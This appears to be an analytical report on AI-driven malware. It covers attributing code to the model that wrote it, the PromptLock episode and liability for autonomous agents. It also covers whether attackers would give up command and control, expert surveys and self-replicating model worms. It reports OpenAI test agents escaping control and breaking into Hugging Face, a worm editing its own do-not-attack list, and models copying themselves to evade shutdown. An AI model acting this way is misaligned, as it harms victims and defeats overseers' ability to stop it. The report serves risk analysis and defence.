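If the weights are missing, investigators may have only the code that the model wrote. When a person writes code, their style can help identify them. *I Can Find You in Seconds! (2025)* tested whether language models could tell if two pieces of code had the same author, and the best model, GPT-4o, was right 87.2% of the time. Picking the author from more than 500 programmers, with one sample from each, was harder. Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) reported the study's accuracy on that task as 65–69% in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*. An attacker who has a model write the code would hide much of their own style.

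However, code written by a model also contains patterns specific to that model. Bisztray and colleagues trained a classifier on C programs to identify which of five models wrote a new program. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, extended the approach to 20 models. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, used solutions to programming puzzles in four languages. All three studies reported high accuracy. Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, set a much harder test with 77 models from 11 families.

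| Study | What the classifier had to identify | Code | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisztray and colleagues | One of 5 models | C | 95.4% correct |
| Tihanyi and colleagues | One of 20 models | JavaScript | 88.5% correct, or 86.8% in the detailed results |
| Guo and colleagues | One of 4 models | C, Go, Java, Python | 92.7% correct without comments, 98.4% with |
| Orel and colleagues | One of 11 families, or a human | Nine languages | Score of 32.8 out of 100 |

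The last score gives each family equal weight and penalises both missed and false identifications, so it is not a percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would score about 6.

Part of the high accuracy in the first three studies comes from comments, the notes that programmers and models add to explain their code. When Bisztray and colleagues removed them, one classifier's accuracy on the five models fell from 92.7% to 85.5%. Structure also matters, since Tihanyi and colleagues' own classifier still identified 83.6% of programs after a tool automatically shortened the names in them. Unfamiliar code is a bigger problem. Guo and colleagues' classifier identified only 69.7% of uncommented Python programs when trained on just the other three languages.

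Those three studies also assumed that the code came from one of the models they included. A classifier trained on only five models will name one of the five even if a sixth wrote the program. Orel and colleagues included models that were missing from the training data, and their classifiers' average score was about 5 for these, compared with 15 for models in the training data. The best classifier recognised 81% of the OpenAI programs but only 24% of those from Qwen, the family that LAMEHUG and the Palisade experiment used. It misclassified almost half the code from StarCoder, another open-weight family, as human-written.

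None of the four studies used malware, which people may edit and investigators often receive in compiled form. Model fingerprints can also be forged, at least in ordinary prose. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) made classifiers attribute text to a chosen model 60.8% of the time. A fingerprint might help investigators decide which provider to ask for records, but it would be poor evidence in a criminal trial.

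### How a university prototype became "AI ransomware"

On 26 August 2025, ESET announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET's researchers had found the program on VirusTotal and correctly worked out how it used a language model. They thought it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work.

ESET updated its account about a week later, after researchers at New York University explained that PromptLock was their Ransomware 3.0 prototype. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing without labeling it as academic work. The ransom note contained a Bitcoin address, normally a useful lead, but it appeared to belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified creator.

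In Rid and Buchanan's terms, ESET had the tactical facts right but didn't know who had made the program or why. The prompts couldn't have shown this, since they would describe a ransomware attack whether the program was made for research or for crime. ESET's questions were answered when its makers came forward. Criminals wouldn't do that, but they might learn from this case to claim that their own malware was research. Universities could reduce the confusion by labelling prototypes and telling security companies about them in advance, though a label alone wouldn't be proof, because anyone can add one.

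### Writing, releasing and answering for an agent

The people who write malware, release it and are held responsible for it may all be different. For WannaCry, the NSA developed the exploit, the Shadow Brokers published it, and the North Korean group built it into a worm. APT28 sent LAMEHUG to its victims, but the malware used a model that Alibaba had trained and Hugging Face ran. Few people would hold Alibaba responsible for that attack.

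An agent adds a difficulty, because the person who released it may not have chosen the victim or expected the damage. That isn't always a defence. Morris argued on appeal that he had not meant to cause harm, but the court ruled in 1991 that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended to access computers without authorisation.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over agents that no human had ordered to attack. The agents' origin is not in doubt, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its experimental models broke into Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its tests poorly and misleading the public about safety. The suit was brought under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. As reported, the claims depend on how OpenAI ran and described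 its tests, not on whether an employee told the agents to attack.

The state wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI says it is strengthening its safeguards. It objects that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

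OpenAI is known to have run the agents, but the evidence is still in dispute. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state also alleges the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

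The suit is unlikely to settle who would be liable for a worm built on an open-weight model. OpenAI developed these agents, ran them on its own computers and could have stopped them. The developer of an open-weight model might not have run the worm or been able to stop it, and whoever did run it might be unknown.

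## Whether attackers would give up control, and what experts expect

Attackers who release malware that needs no operator may be harder to catch, but they can no longer direct it. How many would accept this loss of control depends largely on what they want from the attack.

### What an attacker loses

Without a command-and-control channel, an attacker can't send the malware new instructions. A language model partly makes up for this because it can respond to what it finds on a machine, but not to events elsewhere. If a government agrees to a ceasefire after releasing a worm, or a victim pays a ransom, the malware can't detect the change.

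The attacker also can't correct mistakes in malware that is already running, receives no stolen data and may not know whether the attack worked. An extortionist has to persuade victims that paying will get their files back or keep stolen data private, and has to know who has paid. Identifying who has paid is difficult when many victims send money to the same few addresses, as WannaCry's did.

Finally, the attacker can no longer limit the damage or call off the attack. Built-in limits, such as Stuxnet's expiry date, are a partial substitute, but an agent may not follow them. The Toronto worm, for example, sometimes edited its list of machines not to attack.

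These losses matter much more for some aims than for others:

| What the attacker loses | Espionage | Extortion | Sabotage | Vandalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Serious | Moderate | Minor if the attacker knows the target well | Minor |
| Correction of errors | Serious | Serious | Serious if the target is narrow | Minor |
| Stolen data | Decisive, unless someone carries it out | Serious if the threat is to publish it | None | None |
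| Proof for a ransom | None | Serious | None | None |
| Limits on damage | Serious, since damage attracts attention | Serious, since damage attracts police | Serious for most governments | Often minor |
| Ability to stop | Moderate | Moderate | Serious if circumstances change | Often minor |

Vandals lose the least and spies the most. A saboteur can manage without a channel after enough preparation, as Stuxnet's developers did.

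Attackers could also combine remote control with a local model that takes over if defenders cut the command channel. Defenders could still use the channel to find infected machines, but closing it would no longer stop the attack.

### What past worm authors wanted

Halstead and Righetti reviewed the motives behind 17 major worms released between 1999 and 2017. Four were clearly meant to make money, and two more may have been. Two clearly had a narrow target, such as one country. Another four may have been released to cause widespread disruption or, in some cases, to show off the author's skill. The motives for the other five are unknown, but the researchers doubt they were financial because they see no obvious way the worms could have earned money.

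The four worms that were clearly meant to make money suggest that control matters to attackers with that goal. Storm Worm and Conficker built botnets, which are of little use to someone who can't command them, and some versions of Mimail stole credit card details. Only WannaCry relied on victims to send the money themselves, and its Bitcoin addresses received only about $250,000, partly because of errors in its code and payment system. North Korea has made far more from targeted attacks, including $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange.

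Criminals also have reason to fear a worm that spreads too far. Conficker attracted so much attention that it became "too hot to use" for the Ukrainian group behind it. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it arrested members of the DarkSide group after their attack on the US company Colonial Pipeline caused a diplomatic incident. That attack did not involve a worm, but a worm could easily cause a similar incident by infecting a victim its author never chose.

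Governments face a similar risk. NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine but also damaged companies in Russia, whose military intelligence service had released it.

People who want disruption or recognition have fewer such worries, and they released many of the early worms. Halstead and Righetti attribute the decline in major worms after 2005 mainly to better security, including email filtering and automatic updates. If they are right, many people may still be willing to release a worm but unable to make one that spreads widely.

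The 17 cases are a skewed sample. Each worm is on the list because somebody claimed it caused more than $800 million in damage, so a quiet worm built for spying would probably be missing.

### The GovAI survey

Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). They asked only about worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on many machines. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents, including eight experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17, including four experts. The researchers chose experts who were easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts of the study.

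The survey asked respondents to suppose that AI could help a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an "elite exploit" in three months of full-time work. Such an exploit gives an attacker administrator-level control of widely used software without the victim doing anything. The scenario also assumed that the AI models had no safeguards and that anyone could download them.

Under those assumptions, the median expert put the probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 at 41%, about 3.5 times the estimate without the new capability. The median superforecaster's estimate tripled to 15%.

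Experts' estimates of total annual damage rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion, and superforecasters' estimates rose from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti consider the starting figures implausibly high, because data-damaging worms that each caused at least $1 billion in damage have together averaged only about $1 billion a year since 2009. The relative increases are probably more informative than the dollar amounts.

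The second wave asked how likely it was that at least one member of each group would launch a data-damaging worm within a year if able to do so:

| Group | Researchers' own estimate | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional hackers | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Experienced teams, such as major criminal groups | 4% | 60% | 90% |
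| States such as North Korea and Iran | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Estimates of organised attackers' willingness differ greatly. If the last three groups all had the ability and decided independently, the probability that at least one would attack is 1 − ∏(1 − *w*ᵢ), where *w*ᵢ is each group's willingness. This is 11% with the researchers' figures, 89% with the experts' and 92% with the superforecasters'. Individual answers varied even more, from close to 0% to more than 60% for every group.

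There is much more agreement about individuals, mainly because there are so many of them. The study estimates that there are 10,000 to 100,000 professional hackers. If there are 10,000, only about one in 5,300 needs to be willing to give up control for there to be an 85% chance that at least one is. Most hackers could therefore refuse without making such an attack unlikely, provided that the few who are willing are able to carry it out.

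The median expert in the survey expected AI to reach the assumed capability in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the study gives two dates for each group). AI has advanced considerably since the survey. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which produced 181 working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier Claude model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti say the forecast dates now look conservative, and they can't rule out that a freely available model as capable as Mythos would meet their threshold. Mythos is stronger evidence about when the survey's scenario might come true than about how much damage would follow.

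Respondents also compared unrestricted release of such a model with two alternatives. One kept the model on the developer's servers with safeguards, and the other gave selected defenders four months of early access. The median respondent in each group thought both would reduce the risk, but some respondents doubted four months was long enough to fix the flaws.

The survey had no question about whether attackers would give up command and control, but its answers are still relevant because WannaCry and NotPetya, the study's main examples, spread without an operator. Someone willing to release a similar worm accepts losing much of their control over where it goes. The survey doesn't show whether that person would also go without stolen data or the ability to send new orders, and it doesn't cover spies.

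The survey also excluded worms that change their own code after release. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that such worms, or worms that combine many weaker exploits, might cause severe damage without an elite exploit. The Toronto worm used various ordinary weaknesses, so the survey's threshold may be too high for similar malware.

### Anthropic's forecast and its critics

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of the year, based on how quickly models with up to 30 billion parameters had improved. They added that worms carrying such models might be possible soon afterwards and would have no central point to shut off.

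Nolan reports objections from Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, who called the experiment "engineered to succeed". Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software started the AI programs, that the programs had orders to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The orders are a good reason to doubt that an AI would spread unprompted. They matter much less in judging the threat from malware, because an attacker would give the same orders.

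The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises another criticism, that the controlling model ran elsewhere. This is more serious because it means the test did not show a small model spreading from the devices themselves. Palisade's experiment partly addresses this, since each new copy of Qwen3.6-27B ran on the captured server and attacked the next one, but those servers had much more powerful processors than television boxes do.

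Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that copying a full language model is very different from copying a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself. The article gave the example of a 119-gigabyte model file. His objection still holds for the largest models, but newer results have weakened it for smaller ones. Qwen3.6-27B has less than a quarter of the parameters of the model in that file but copied itself at least as often. The Toronto researchers also write on their blog, CleverHans, that people had wrongly dismissed small, free models as too weak to be a serious threat.

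An attacker could also avoid moving a model. *Personality self-replicators* notes that agents such as OpenClaw consist of text files of about 50 kilobytes, compared with 119 gigabytes for Palisade's file. But these agents usually call a model on someone else's server, so they need an outside connection that a local model doesn't.

One objection is that the experiments used easy targets. The Toronto network was "deliberately vulnerable" (The Hacker News, 2026), and Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared test environments like Palisade's to "soft jelly" (Futurism, *Be Fruitful and Multiply*). The objection remains strong for well-run company networks, which none of the experiments tested, but it is weaker for home devices, because botnets such as Kimwolf and BADBOX 2.0 have already controlled millions of them.

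O'Reilly also expects the results to look much less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring. Security researcher Dan Lahav similarly says in The New York Times' *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) that AI agents "do weird stuff" that can trigger defences, but he warns that they will improve. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, is much more pessimistic and thinks it may soon be impossible to shut down an AI that has copied itself to thousands of computers. His team argues that copies in several countries would create a "jurisdictional nightmare", according to The Decoder.

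Both sides have a point because they are considering different networks. A company with a security team might notice a worm's failed attacks within a day, while the owner of a television box might never notice them.

**Cheaper methods.** Watkins expects criminals to use agents mainly to speed up familiar attacks. The field evidence supports him, since the people who used the agents in Anthropic's misuse reports kept their control channels. The usual reply, explained in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, is that each new infection would cost the attacker nothing because victims' computers would do the work. But attackers would still have to build and test the worm, and they already steal access to commercial models. New laboratory results have done little to weaken the objection that attackers have cheaper methods, because a worm that works well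 can still be a poor way to make money.

Mike Wilkes, security chief at Aikido Security, told TechTarget that attackers have presumably begun work on similar tools, but that companies needn't panic. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. That is true of spreading without an operator, which worms have done since 1988, but working out a different attack for each machine is new.

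### What evidence could settle

In January 2027, anyone with the same test could easily check Zhou and Freeman's forecast by running the best small models and seeing whether they match GLM-5.2. A more demanding version of the test would put passwords on the devices and require each installed model to continue the spread alone. Surveys of home and office networks could show how many machines are poorly protected and able to run a useful model.

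Researchers could also measure how often an agent breaks the limits its maker sets. The results would affect defenders' plans and attackers' choices. If agents reliably avoided forbidden targets, governments and criminal groups would have one less reason to keep a person in charge.

Tests like these can't show whether a particular group would release such a worm. Russia does not appear to have released another since NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti suggest that it may fear the backlash, lack suitable exploits or prefer to save them for espionage. Intercepted messages or captured malware might show which explanation is correct, but the answer could change with circumstances. The researchers put the chance that any of the most capable states would launch a data-damaging worm in a given year at about 3%, but at 20% to 50% if two of those states were at war.
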